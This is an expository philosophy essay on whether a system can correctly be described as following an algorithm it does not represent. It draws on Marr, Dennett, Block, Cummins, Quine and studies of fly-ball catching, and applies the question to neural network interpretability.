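# Whether an algorithmic description of a system can be correct when the system does not represent the algorithm

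## Fitting, running and representing an algorithm

An algorithm is a finite list of steps that leads from an input to an output, such as the school method of adding two numbers column by column. Scientists often use algorithms to describe things that nobody programmed. A linguist may describe a speaker as applying rules of grammar, a neuroscientist may describe the visual system as working out depth from two flat images, and a researcher who studies artificial neural networks may conclude that a network has learned a particular method of arithmetic. Usually they can't point to a place inside the system where the steps are stated. Philosophers of cognitive science have argued for decades about when such a description is correct, and researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks now face the same problem.

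Part of the trouble is that people say a system "follows" an algorithm when it could be related to the algorithm in any of several ways. A planet, a pocket calculator and a computer with a stored program are enough to show the differences.

### A planet, a calculator and a computer

A system *fits* an algorithm when it produces the outputs the algorithm would produce, whatever goes on inside the system. For example, a planet's path agrees with an equation of motion, so an astronomer who knows the planet's current position and velocity can use a laptop to calculate where it will be next month, perhaps by advancing its position in thousands of small time steps. The planet fits the laptop's algorithm because it ends up where the algorithm predicts.

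Fit is easy to achieve. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, points out that a set mousetrap reliably turns trippings into snappings but computes nothing. Cummins says the same of planets, and contrasts them with missiles, some of which do compute their trajectories. Campbell and Yang (2019), in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, disagree about planets. They defend an account on which a physical system computes a function if, under some fixed way of reading its states as inputs and outputs, every input state would reliably lead to the right output state. The solar system meets this condition, and they accept that it computes. The philosopher Jack Copeland had objected that an algorithm for the laws of motion might require shifting the digits in a register (a small memory slot) one place to the right, and the solar system has no registers. Campbell and Yang argue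 that the solar system still meets Copeland's own conditions for computing. Either way, the planet's motion matches the laptop's answer without the laptop's registers, so matching answers don't establish that the steps match.

Fit is also a matter of degree. An adder that goes wrong only on astronomically large numbers is still an adder for most purposes, but one that goes wrong on everything above 7 probably isn't. McClamrock (1991) gives both examples in *Marr's Three Levels* and doubts that any general rule sets how close real behaviour must come to the ideal.

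Now the calculator. Someone presses the keys for 27 + 35 and the display shows 62. Numbers are not physical states, so strictly speaking the machine turns key presses into display patterns. Cummins explains why this still counts as adding. Write *g* for the machine's own function from presses to displays, and *I* for an interpretation that pairs presses and displays with numbers. The machine adds if there is an *I* such that

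*g*(*x*) = *y* if and only if +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*).

If we read the presses as a pair of numbers and the display as a number, the display is always the sum of the pair.

That formula concerns only the input and output of the whole process. For the steps in between, Cummins suggests drawing the program as a flow chart in which each box is a small step with its own input and output. The machine executes the program if the arrows between the boxes correspond to causal connections in the machine. In column addition, one part of the circuit takes the 7 and the 5 and yields a 2 and a carry of 1. The carry then causes the next part to yield 6 instead of 5. A system *implements* an algorithm when the causal relations among its internal states match the steps of the algorithm. Philosophers disagree about what the match requires.

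Unlike the calculator, the computer keeps its instructions in memory, as numbers that its processor reads and carries out one after another. McClamrock points out that the same number can be a command at one point in a program and a quantity to be added at another. If a programmer replaces the number that means "add" with the one that means "subtract", the same hardware subtracts, whereas someone would have to change the calculator's circuits to make it do so. A system *represents* an algorithm when it contains a state that stands for the algorithm's rules and that the system consults when it acts. Having a scanned textbook with the rules of long division on its disk isn't enough for a laptop to represent the algorithm, because the laptop doesn't consult the textbook when it divides.

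The same algorithm can be wired into one machine and stored in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, engineers built some early programs directly into the wiring, and the first programs consisted only of patterns of physical levers. A modern computer still has a wired layer at the bottom, since its processor does not look up how to read an instruction.

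### Data and rules

The sentence "the system represents the algorithm" can mean that the system represents the algorithm's data, which for addition are the numbers to be added, the carries and the sum. It can also mean that the system represents the algorithm's rules, such as "when a column comes to more than nine, carry one". Much confusion comes from not distinguishing these two meanings.

A calculator runs an algorithm for addition without representing it. The example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Spitzer (2016) sets it out and extends it in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. According to Dennett, the calculator explicitly represents only the questions, the answers and "a variety of interim results", not the rules for adding. Its engineers knew the rules of arithmetic and designed the circuits to conform to them, so the circuits need no statement of the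 rules. A rule that a system carries out because of how it is built, without storing a statement of it, is a *wired-in rule*.

Spitzer contrasts this with a calculator that works from a look-up table. Given 2 + 2, it finds the entry for that pair and displays the stored answer, 4. The device stores and uses a list of answers, which is not a method. It also never produces a carry, so it fits column addition without implementing it. The two calculators could be indistinguishable from the outside.

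A state inside the calculator can stand for 27 even if the display shows different digits. Cummins imagines a machine with mislabelled buttons and crossed display wires. One could still find out which state stood for which number by looking for the interpretation under which the machine adds. Spitzer starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's stricter idea that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. The calculator's digit states seem to count as representations on both accounts.

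Spitzer also argues that wired-in rules should be called "tacit representations", because the circuitry carries information about how to add and by design has the function of carrying it. In that sense, the calculator does represent its rules. The disagreement is partly about a word, but a rule that a system stores and consults does differ from one that is merely built in, and reserving "represent" for the stored kind keeps that difference clear. On that usage, the cases are as follows.

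| System and algorithm | Fits it | Implements it | Represents its data | Represents its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet; the laptop's time-step method | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Calculator with a wired-in adder; column addition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calculator with a look-up table; column addition | Yes | No | Only the numbers added and the sum | No |
| Computer with a stored program; column addition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

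### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of how a description of behaviour relates to a description of steps. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book on vision, he says that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrates with a supermarket cash register.

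The *computational* level concerns what the device computes and why. Marr's cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr takes these conditions to define addition uniquely, which is a little too strong, since adding hours on a clock face also meets all four. But they do show that the register adds because of shoppers' expectations, not because of its machinery. *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) recommends treating the "what" and the "why" separately where possible, since answers to "why" tend to be more speculative.

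The *algorithmic* level concerns how the device gets from input to output. It covers the steps and the format of the data, which depend on each other. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and a multiplication method that is easy in decimal or binary is much harder in Roman numerals. The *implementational* level concerns what the device is made of. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as a register full of transistors, and Marr mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard unbeatable method.

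Fit belongs to the "what" half of the computational level. To say which algorithm a system implements is to make a claim at the algorithmic level, and the computational level does not settle it, because many algorithms can compute one function. Take the function that gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

- Start at zero and add 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to *n*.
- Multiply *n* by *n* + 1 and halve the result.

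For *n* = 100, the adding method and the multiplying method both give 5,050. The adding method's running total passes through 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the multiplying method produces 10,100 as an intermediate value. The two methods give the same output for every *n*, so inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish them.

Other behaviour, such as timing and errors, can sometimes distinguish between algorithms. The adding method takes longer as *n* grows, and algorithms often break down in different ways under strain. Marr reports that experiments on human perception ruled out the first algorithm that he and Tomaso Poggio had proposed for matching the images from the two eyes, and supported their second, although both had the same computational theory. But behavioural evidence can also fail to distinguish between very different algorithms. Cooper and Peebles describe an experiment in which people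 learned to diagnose virtual patients, choosing which symptoms to ask about and getting feedback on each diagnosis. The experimenters built one kind of model that updated probabilities, one that strengthened or weakened links between symptoms and diseases, and one that tested hypotheses. With extra assumptions specific to each, such as a bias towards confirming questions or a memory that decays, all three reproduced the main features of what people did.

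Marr's scheme suggests that each system has a single algorithmic level, and this needs correcting before the scheme is applied to brains or networks. McClamrock objects that the number of such levels has to be found out case by case. For example, a computer can be correctly described both as running an accounting program written in Lisp and, at the same time, as running the machine instructions that carry out each Lisp command. McClamrock would treat Marr's levels as three kinds of question to ask about any layer of organisation.

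### Neural networks, activations and interventions

A *neural network* is a large set of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from units in earlier layers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the outcome on. The number a unit produces for a given input to the network is its *activation*. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many examples, until the network's outputs are good enough.

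Networks normally run on stored-program computers, but this doesn't show that they represent their algorithms. The computer stores instructions for multiplying weights by activations and adding the products. If a network has learned to add or to play chess, those instructions contain nothing about carrying or about knights. The disputed algorithm belongs to a higher layer, in McClamrock's sense, where the distinction between stored and wired-in rules arises again. The post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, borrows from Dennett in raising it. A network might look up an explicit representation of how a knight moves and apply it, or a collection of circuits and rules of thumb might produce legal knight moves without any such representation. Looking things up has to stop somewhere, since even a network with a perfect internal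 picture of the board still has to get from the picture to a move.

Researchers can investigate which steps a system goes through by intervening on it as well as by observing it. An *intervention* sets an internal state to a chosen value so that the experimenter can see what changes downstream. Campbell and Yang, for example, imagine God's hand reaching in to reposition the planets. Suppose an experimenter forces the carry to 0 while the calculator is adding 27 and 35. If the calculator implements column addition, it should now display 52 instead of 62. The look-up device has no carry to force. Researchers also intervene on the activations of a network. This is easy because every activation is a number in a computer's memory that they can read and overwrite, but it is much harder to know which activations, if any, play the role of the carry.

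When a system fits an algorithm, what else, if anything, must be true for it to be correct to say that the system follows that algorithm? Must the system represent the algorithm's rules? One answer is that nothing else is needed, because a description that captures the system's behaviour is already correct. A much stricter answer is that the system must represent the algorithm by storing its rules and consulting them when it acts. An intermediate view is that the system must implement the algorithm, so that its internal causes match the algorithm's steps, whether or not it stores any statement of those steps.

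## The view that capturing the behaviour is enough

People often predict what other people and machines will do without knowing what goes on inside them. Those who think that capturing the behaviour is enough start from that success. On this view, a description is true of a system if it predicts what the system will do in a wide range of situations, far better than we could without it. How the system produces that behaviour is a separate question, and the description can stay true even if the inner steps are nothing like it.

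### The program that gets its queen out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Cummins (1986) quotes and analyses Dennett's account in *Inexplicit Information*. The remark is useful to anyone who plays against the program, because lesser pieces can harass a queen that comes out too soon. Yet the program contains no state that means anything like "I should get my queen out early". It explicitly represents many other things, and the habit emerges from the rest of what it does.

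Cummins imagines several ways a program could come to bring its queen out early. It might check its pieces from least to most valuable, turning to a stronger piece only when it finds no acceptable move with a weaker one. If its designers were thinking of the middle game, they might have made it favour aggressive moves. Few moves are aggressive at the start of a game, so the weaker pieces would keep failing the test and the program would reach the queen too soon. Or the program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Or it might just carry out an instruction to bring the queen out early, without being able to examine or reason about that instruction.

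The designer's remark fits all of these programs when they play good opponents. Against other opponents, the programs would probably behave differently from one another. The program with poor tactics might well keep its queen at home against a beginner, who wouldn't know how to exploit them. Cummins thinks the remark is misleading about this program, since early queen moves are really the opponent's goal. Stopping the early queen moves would also require a different change to each program.

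Cummins allows that Dennett may have meant only that the program behaves as if it had the goal. On that reading, the remark is true of all the programs. A supporter of the view will see nothing wrong with that, because the remark is meant for predicting where the queen will go, not for repairing the program.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a reason to call such a description true rather than merely useful. His argument is about compression and begins with pictures made of dots.

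A picture with ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white, can be sent by reporting every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no answer). If the picture shows alternating black and white vertical bars, each ten dots wide, with a few dots the wrong colour, the sender can instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so listing nine exceptions takes about 90 bits, and the whole message is still far shorter than 900 bits. If the dots are completely random, no description is shorter than the full record. Dennett takes this idea of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and argues, conversely, that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the raw record, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it.

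One can't just agree to call this picture "F" and send one letter, because the scheme has to work for any picture. Giving every possible picture its own name requires names 900 bits long.

A description can pass the test and still make mistakes. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both get rich, so if Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, Jones can reply that betting on it makes money. Scientists also accept some error in return for easier predictions when they use Newton's mechanics in place of Einstein's, or treat buyers and sellers as perfectly rational. So a single system can have more than one correct description, and those descriptions can disagree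 about some cases.

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is an example closer to algorithms. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, that all update together in steps. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. But people who watch it soon start talking about larger things, like "gliders", groups of five cells that travel diagonally. In principle, people could use gliders and similar parts to build a general-purpose computer that plays chess against itself, on a grid of about ten trillion cells.

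Predicting the next move from the rule for cells would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could just look for a good move. Predicting this way is riskier, because the program may play badly and stray cells may drift in and break the machine. It still takes vastly less computation, and Dennett counts the chess pattern as real.

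But an opponent can agree with all of this. Somebody built the imaginary grid to run a chess program, so the chess description matches a process in the grid. The example makes it plausible that high-level descriptions can be true, but it doesn't show that good prediction makes them true.

That also requires Dennett to claim that the order in a system's behaviour need not come from a similarly ordered process inside it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that if talk of beliefs works, it must be because the brain contains structures that correspond to the beliefs, with some noise added. Dennett replies with another procedure for making bars. It scatters black dots so that they are densest around five evenly spaced positions, then repeatedly picks a small window at random and turns every dot in it to the majority colour there. Fairly sharp bars appear, although no step specifies where an edge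 should go. Dennett accepts that close inspection can still distinguish these bars from ones that a program drew with clean edges and then added noise to, but says it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both pictures as bars.

He also explains why a description could work so well when nothing inside the system represents it. Natural selection and learning tend to produce good designs. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though no bird needs to represent them. Similarly, a "rule of thought" may be a wise rule that any well-designed thinker would end up conforming to. This is a better explanation of the fit than luck, and it probably covers many cases in biology, but it does not identify the process that selection produced.

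Two people might agree exactly about what a device will do and yet describe it as running different abstract machines, because they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett accepts that, on this view, there is no answer to the question of which machine it really is. The same problem arises with the adding and multiplying methods of summing the numbers from 1 to *n*. A record of the outputs gives no reason to prefer either method, except in so far as one is shorter to write down. A supporter of the view therefore has to say either that both algorithms are correct descriptions of any device that gives these outputs, or that there is no fact about which one it runs. The supporter could avoid this by adding the device's internal states to the record, which the compression test allows, but then those states would determine which algorithm is correct, and capturing the behaviour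 would not be enough.

### As-if models

Some scientists openly accept that their models are not about the inner process. Such *as-if models* summarise or predict behaviour without any claim about the process that produces it.

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic example in a 1953 essay. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths, could judge the angles exactly by eye and could do the calculations instantly. Friedman didn't believe that players do this, but he argued that anyone who couldn't reach roughly the same results wouldn't be an expert. He used the example to defend models in which firms maximise their profits, since firms that fall far short tend to go out of business. As with the birds' wings, selection is supposed to explain why the description fits.

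Bayesian models of perception can work in the same way. They describe how an ideal observer would combine uncertain evidence, using the rules of probability. For example, suppose someone judges the width of a block by looking at it and feeling it. Call the estimate from sight *v* and the estimate from touch *t*, and let σ² stand for the variance of each, a measure of how much it scatters from one attempt to the next. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, and the observer has no other information, the best combined estimate is

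(*v*/σ*ᵥ*² + *t*/σ*ₜ*²) ÷ (1/σ*ᵥ*² + 1/σ*ₜ*²).

The best estimate from two senses gives more weight to the more reliable one. If sight suggests 50 millimetres, touch suggests 56, and touch has twice the variance, the best estimate is 52. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks reported in 2002 that people who judged the height of a ridge by sight and touch came close to this rule, and relied more on touch as the visual image became noisier. A researcher can use the formula to summarise such judgements without claiming that any part of the brain stores a variance or divides by it.

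As-if models make no claim about the process behind a behaviour, so discovering a different process can't refute them, but this also limits what they explain. Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, quotes an old complaint by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence. They wrote that to understand a magic trick, we need to know how the rabbit got into the hat, not just be able to predict that it will come out. Some weather models are purely predictive in this way, but cognitive scientists usually want what Richmond calls a process model, which describes the internal process that produces the behaviour.

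According to Richmond, a neuroscientist can use the language of computing to describe causes in the brain without first proving that the brain is a computer. Similarly, a physicist can describe a moving body with calculus even though the body needn't do calculus, and engineers have used the equations of fluids to study traffic jams. This position resembles an as-if view but requires more than fit, because the borrowed language has to describe the brain's causal processes well.

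### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves perfectly but, in his opinion, has no intelligence at all. He was arguing against a view that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to that view, being intelligent, at least in conversation, means being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

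Block's machine relies on the fact that the number of conversations people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team of programmers could list all of those in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It can go on like this for an hour, answering everything sensibly. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

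Block's argument is about intelligence, but it also applies to algorithms, perhaps even more strongly. He allows that Martians could be intelligent with internal machinery quite different from ours, as long as it isn't of a kind that rules out intelligence, as a list of ready-made replies does. Attributing an algorithm to a system is a more specific claim than calling it intelligent, because an algorithm is a particular series of steps. For an hour, the machine gives replies that Aunt Bertha's steps could produce, whatever those steps are, without carrying out any of them. The look-up calculator does the same on a small scale.

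The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates roughly that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking is about what intelligence *is*. He adds that programmers could shrink the list by storing shared openings only once, restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or aiming to imitate an ordinary person who gets bored and rambles.

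Supporters of the behavioural view have a better argument from the numbers. The machine's list is very nearly a raw record of behaviour, which a good description compresses. A real device has limited memory, so if it correctly answers far more questions than it could store answers to, it must be doing something more economical than looking them up. Its behaviour is therefore some evidence about its inner process. Block considers a version of this reply, based on Newell and Simon's idea that intelligence lies in avoiding searches that explode in size. He seems right to answer that anyone who adds such a condition has conceded the main point, because it is a condition on the inner process. The memory argument also excludes only pure look-up and leaves many economical processes possible. In small domains it doesn't exclude even look-up, since a table for adding two single digits has just a hundred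 entries, and a system that reads short strings of letters might also rely on stored answers.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, denies that the machine's behaviour is perfect. According to the reply, the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block had anticipated one objection of this sort, that a list made last year would give poor answers about this week's news. He answers that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss the news either, and that the programmers could choose to imitate a castaway. The reply would succeed only if some flaw in behaviour had to remain however well the programmers did their work, and it is hard to see what that flaw would be in an hour-long conversation.

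A supporter could also accept the result. "It answers as Aunt Bertha would" predicts what the machine will type, so it captures a real pattern, and where that pattern came from is a separate question whose answer involves the programmers. This position is consistent, but the description is unreliable for predicting the effects of changes inside the machine. Erasing one conversation from the list makes the machine go wrong in that conversation and nowhere else, whereas damage to a general method of answering questions would spread much further.

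### Catching a fly ball

Baseball supplies a real case in which a natural description of behaviour turned out to be wrong. An outfielder sees a ball leave the bat, runs, and arrives where it comes down. It is tempting to say that the outfielder calculates where the ball will land. Brown University (2010) sets out this idea and two rivals:

- Fielders use an unconscious model of the physical world to work out the ball's path and predict its landing point.
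- Fielders run so that the image of the ball appears to travel in a straight line.
- Fielders watch how fast their line of sight to the ball is rising, and run so that it neither speeds up nor slows down.

The rule about the rising line of sight dates from 1968 and goes by the name of *optical acceleration cancellation*. It works because of a neat piece of geometry. Let the ball leave the bat with horizontal speed *u*, let *g* be the acceleration due to gravity, and let *T* be the time the ball spends in the air. Ignore air resistance and the height of the fielder's eyes. At time *t* the ball's height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*). A fielder who stands where the ball will land is at a horizontal distance of *u*(*T* − *t*) from it. The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the height divided by the distance, and *T* − *t* cancels:

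tan α = *gt*/(2*u*).

So for a fielder in the right place, the tangent grows at a steady rate until the catch. Take a ball that sets off at 20 metres per second both forwards and upwards, and round gravity to 10. It lands after four seconds, 80 metres away. Three fielders who stand still would see the tangent of the angle change like this:

| Time after the hit | Fielder at 70 m (ball will land behind) | Fielder at 80 m (right place) | Fielder at 90 m (ball will land in front) |
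|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 seconds | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the ball's apparent rise speeds up, the fielder should back away, and if it slows down, the fielder should run in. A fielder who keeps correcting this way reaches the right spot without working out where it is.

The three theories are hard to tell apart using ordinary fly balls, because they all predict successful catches and similar running paths. Fink, Foo and Warren therefore used virtual reality to change the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), they recruited twelve players from the university's teams, eight in baseball and four in softball. Each player wore a headset that displayed the ball and ran freely in a space forty feet square, while the researchers recorded the positions of the head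 and the glove. Some balls followed paths that would be impossible for a real ball. A fielder who relied on a mental model of physics should mispredict such a path, whereas one who used the gaze rule should keep adjusting to what was in view. The players moved as the gaze rule predicts, and Fink and colleagues found that their movements conflicted with both of the other theories.

A study of twelve skilled athletes in a room about twelve metres across can't settle how outfielders catch, because outfielders sometimes have to sprint a long way. But altering the ball in mid-flight is a good test, because it distinguishes between theories that ordinary catches can't.

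The case isn't really a counterexample to the view that capturing the behaviour is enough. Running paths are behaviour, and "calculates the landing point" was rejected because it predicted them badly when the ball did something odd, so behavioural evidence was enough to correct the mistake. The case does show how much depends on the range of situations that a description has to cover. Before the experiment, someone could have watched a thousand catches and found that the calculating description fitted them all. The gaze rule that replaced it has so far passed the same kind of test. The players ran as it predicts, which doesn't establish that anything in their brains computes a tangent.

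### Must the parts of a model match the parts of the mechanism?

Many philosophers of neuroscience think that a model that only captures behaviour doesn't explain it, however accurate the model is. Povich gives examples in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. Snell's law describes exactly how far light bends when it passes from air into water, but not why it bends.

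Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism responsible. Its variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, to what those parts do or to how they are organised. The mathematical dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts.

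One of the models they discuss concerns finger movements. People wag both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. They can start with mirrored movements (both fingers towards the middle, then both away) or with parallel ones (both to the left, then both to the right). As the metronome speeds up, people who began with parallel movements involuntarily switch to mirrored ones. Povich gives the equation that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz used to describe this, where ϕ is how far one finger's cycle is out of step with the other's:

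dϕ/d*t* = −*a* sin ϕ − 2*b* sin 2ϕ.

Mirrored movement corresponds to ϕ = 0 and parallel movement to ϕ = π. If the fingers start slightly off ϕ = π, the error in the equation shrinks when *b*/*a* is more than ¼ and grows when it is less. The ratio falls as the fingers speed up. The equation therefore predicts that parallel movement is stable at low speed and abruptly becomes unstable as speed increases, while mirrored movement is stable throughout, which matches what people do. But ϕ describes the fingers, and *a* and *b* are set to make the equation fit. None of them stands for a part of the nervous system, so by Kaplan and Craver's standard the equation describes the switch without explaining it.

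In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf argues that this standard is too strict for psychology. Good psychological models often contain elements that don't correspond to any distinct part of the brain, but they are still explanatory.

One of Weiskopf's examples is JIM, John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of how people recognise objects. It picks out edges in a line drawing, uses them to find simple solid shapes such as blocks, cylinders and cones, works out how the shapes fit together and compares the result with what it has stored. It has much the same strengths and weaknesses as people. Resizing, moving or mirror-reversing the picture hardly affects its performance, but rotating the picture makes it worse. To keep track of which features belong to the same shape, JIM makes the units for those features fire at the same moment, using special links that carry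 signals infinitely fast. Hummel and Biederman knew that no such links exist. Weiskopf treats them as a useful fiction that stands in for the fact that distant groups of neurons somehow fire together.

Another example is ALCOVE, a model that sorts new objects into categories by comparing them with remembered examples. It contains "attentional gates" that make some features count for more than others, so that colour matters a lot in one task and shape in another. Weiskopf says that a gate need not have a specific location in the brain, because attention might affect the comparison through processes spread over large areas.

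Weiskopf argues that such a model is explanatory, even if its parts aren't parts of the brain, because we can use it to work out what would happen if things were different and how to change the outcome. Experimenters can reward people for attending to a feature, or distract them, and see whether they sort objects as the model predicts. Under Craver's tests, a real part of a mechanism should have stable properties, be detectable by several independent methods, respond to manipulation and play a role in normal conditions. Weiskopf argues that attentional gates pass all of these tests.

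The disagreement is partly about what the word "part" means. Povich allows a part of a mechanism to have unclear boundaries or be spread over several places. On that definition, many of Weiskopf's models could meet the mapping requirement. Weiskopf objects that if something spread across the cortex can be a part, it is unclear what calling a system a mechanism adds. Both want the model to get the causes right, but they differ over how local the causes have to be.

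Even if Weiskopf's argument succeeds, it gives little support to the view that capturing the behaviour is enough, because the models he defends also make coarse-grained claims about what happens inside the system. He agrees that some models are merely descriptive, but in the ones he defends, earlier stages represent earlier stages of real processing, and links between stages represent real causal influence. Accepting a successful model may not commit us to every part of it, however. One can accept that the brain binds features through synchronised firing but reject the infinitely fast links that JIM uses to do this.

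### Explaining by the function a system computes

Another defence of descriptions that leave out the inner steps is that some explanations in cognitive science may be meant to cover only which function a system computes and why that function suits its task. The philosopher Frances Egan has developed an account of this kind. Rusanen and Lappi's *On The Scope of Mechanistic Explanation in Cognitive Sciences* summarises her as holding that a computational explanation specifies the mathematical function from inputs to outputs that the system computes.

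Neuroscientists often say that the brain guides a reaching hand by working out the displacement between the hand and its target. In the simplest version, this is subtraction. If the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (30, 25), in centimetres, the movement needed is (20, 5). Knowing that a system computes this function helps us understand why its reaches succeed from any starting position and predict how they would fail. If a distorting lens made the cup appear five centimetres too far to the right, the hand should go five centimetres too far to the right. The explanation and the prediction both hold regardless of how the system does the subtraction.

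Rusanen and Lappi argue that explanations of this sort are genuine, even though they don't describe causes. Some of these explanations use the task to explain the machinery. For example, a good answer to why a particular connection between neurons changes may be that the change stores a quantity the system needs to compute another. Others show why a certain kind of task requires a certain kind of information, whatever device performs it. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, also argues that computational explanation in neuroscience is distinct from mapping models onto mechanisms.

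Kaplan has objected that Marr did not treat every algorithm with the right inputs and outputs as an equally good account of how a particular system works. Rusanen and Lappi agree. They say that an explanation of how human brains actually perform a computation has to describe real processes, so evidence about the brain matters. They treat explanations as independent of such evidence only when the question is what the system computes and why.

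This is a good defence of using fit to explain a system, but not of using it to name an algorithm, which by Rusanen and Lappi's own account needs evidence about the process. Richmond adds that Egan's view may be more modest than the one philosophers often credit her with, which is that a system computes whatever function its states can be mapped onto. In correspondence with Richmond, Egan said only that a successful computational explanation requires such a mapping.

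### What would count as a counterexample

These disputes go on partly because the sides don't recognise the same cases as counterexamples.

For Dennett, a description is wrong when its predictions fail too often, or when its defenders can rescue it only with increasingly silly excuses. That is why the impossible fly balls count against "calculates the landing point". An unexpected internal mechanism does not count against a description, so a determined supporter of this view would not be persuaded by Block's machine. Such a supporter might be persuaded by two systems that behave alike in every ordinary situation, if describing them alike led to mistakes about something else the supporter wants to predict, such as what each will do after damage. But the supporter could reply that behaviour after damage is still behaviour, and ask for a description that covers it. This is a weakness in the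 view, because nobody has a principled way to decide how much can count as behaviour before the view turns into its rival.

Kaplan and Craver would have to give up their requirement if a model clearly explained a phenomenon but had no plausible mapping onto the mechanism. Weiskopf offers JIM and ALCOVE as such models. A defender of the requirement can answer that they are unfinished sketches of mechanisms, or that they only describe the phenomenon. Because that answer could be used to dismiss every candidate, the two sides need a test they both accept, and they more or less have one. Povich notes that defenders and critics of mechanistic explanation alike expect an explanation to show what would have happened if things had been different, and to give some control over the outcome. Weiskopf's case would be weaker if models without a mapping did badly on that test, for instance if disrupting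 people's attention changed how they sorted objects in ways that ALCOVE's gates can't reproduce.

An account that explains a system by the function it computes is harder to challenge with facts about neurons, because it makes no claims about them. It fails if the system computes a different function or if the function does not suit the task. To show that such explanations are never independent of the process, a critic would need an example of two systems that compute the same function for the same purpose, but where the correct explanation of why they compute it differs only because their inner steps differ.

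## The view that the algorithm must be represented

On the strictest view, a system follows an algorithm only if it contains the rules and consults them when it acts. A cook with a recipe meets this condition, because the cook reads the line about eggs, breaks the eggs, and would have done something else if the line had been different. But nobody has found an explicit set of grammar rules stored in a speaker's head, so the condition may rule out most of the cases scientists care about.

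### Quine's schoolboys

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines Danish boys who learn English at two schools. One school teaches an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine supposes that the two grammars allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences (he admits that the real ones don't quite), so the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what every boy says, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it, meaning that it plays a causal role in what they say. Quine adds that people must know a rule and be able to state it for the rule to guide them.

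By that standard, neither grammar guides native speakers of English, because most of them can't state the rules of either. Quine counts both grammars as correct because both fit native speech. Native speakers obey the rules only in the sense that their speech conforms to them, as a dropped stone obeys the law of falling bodies.

Quine's account of guidance requires both that a rule be among the causes of what someone says and that the speaker be able to state it. But a rule might meet the first condition without meeting the second. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that speakers have *tacit knowledge* of their grammar, an inner state that explains what they say as a rule would, even though they can't state the rule. If he is right, two grammars that allow the same sentences need not be equally correct, because speakers may tacitly know only one of them.

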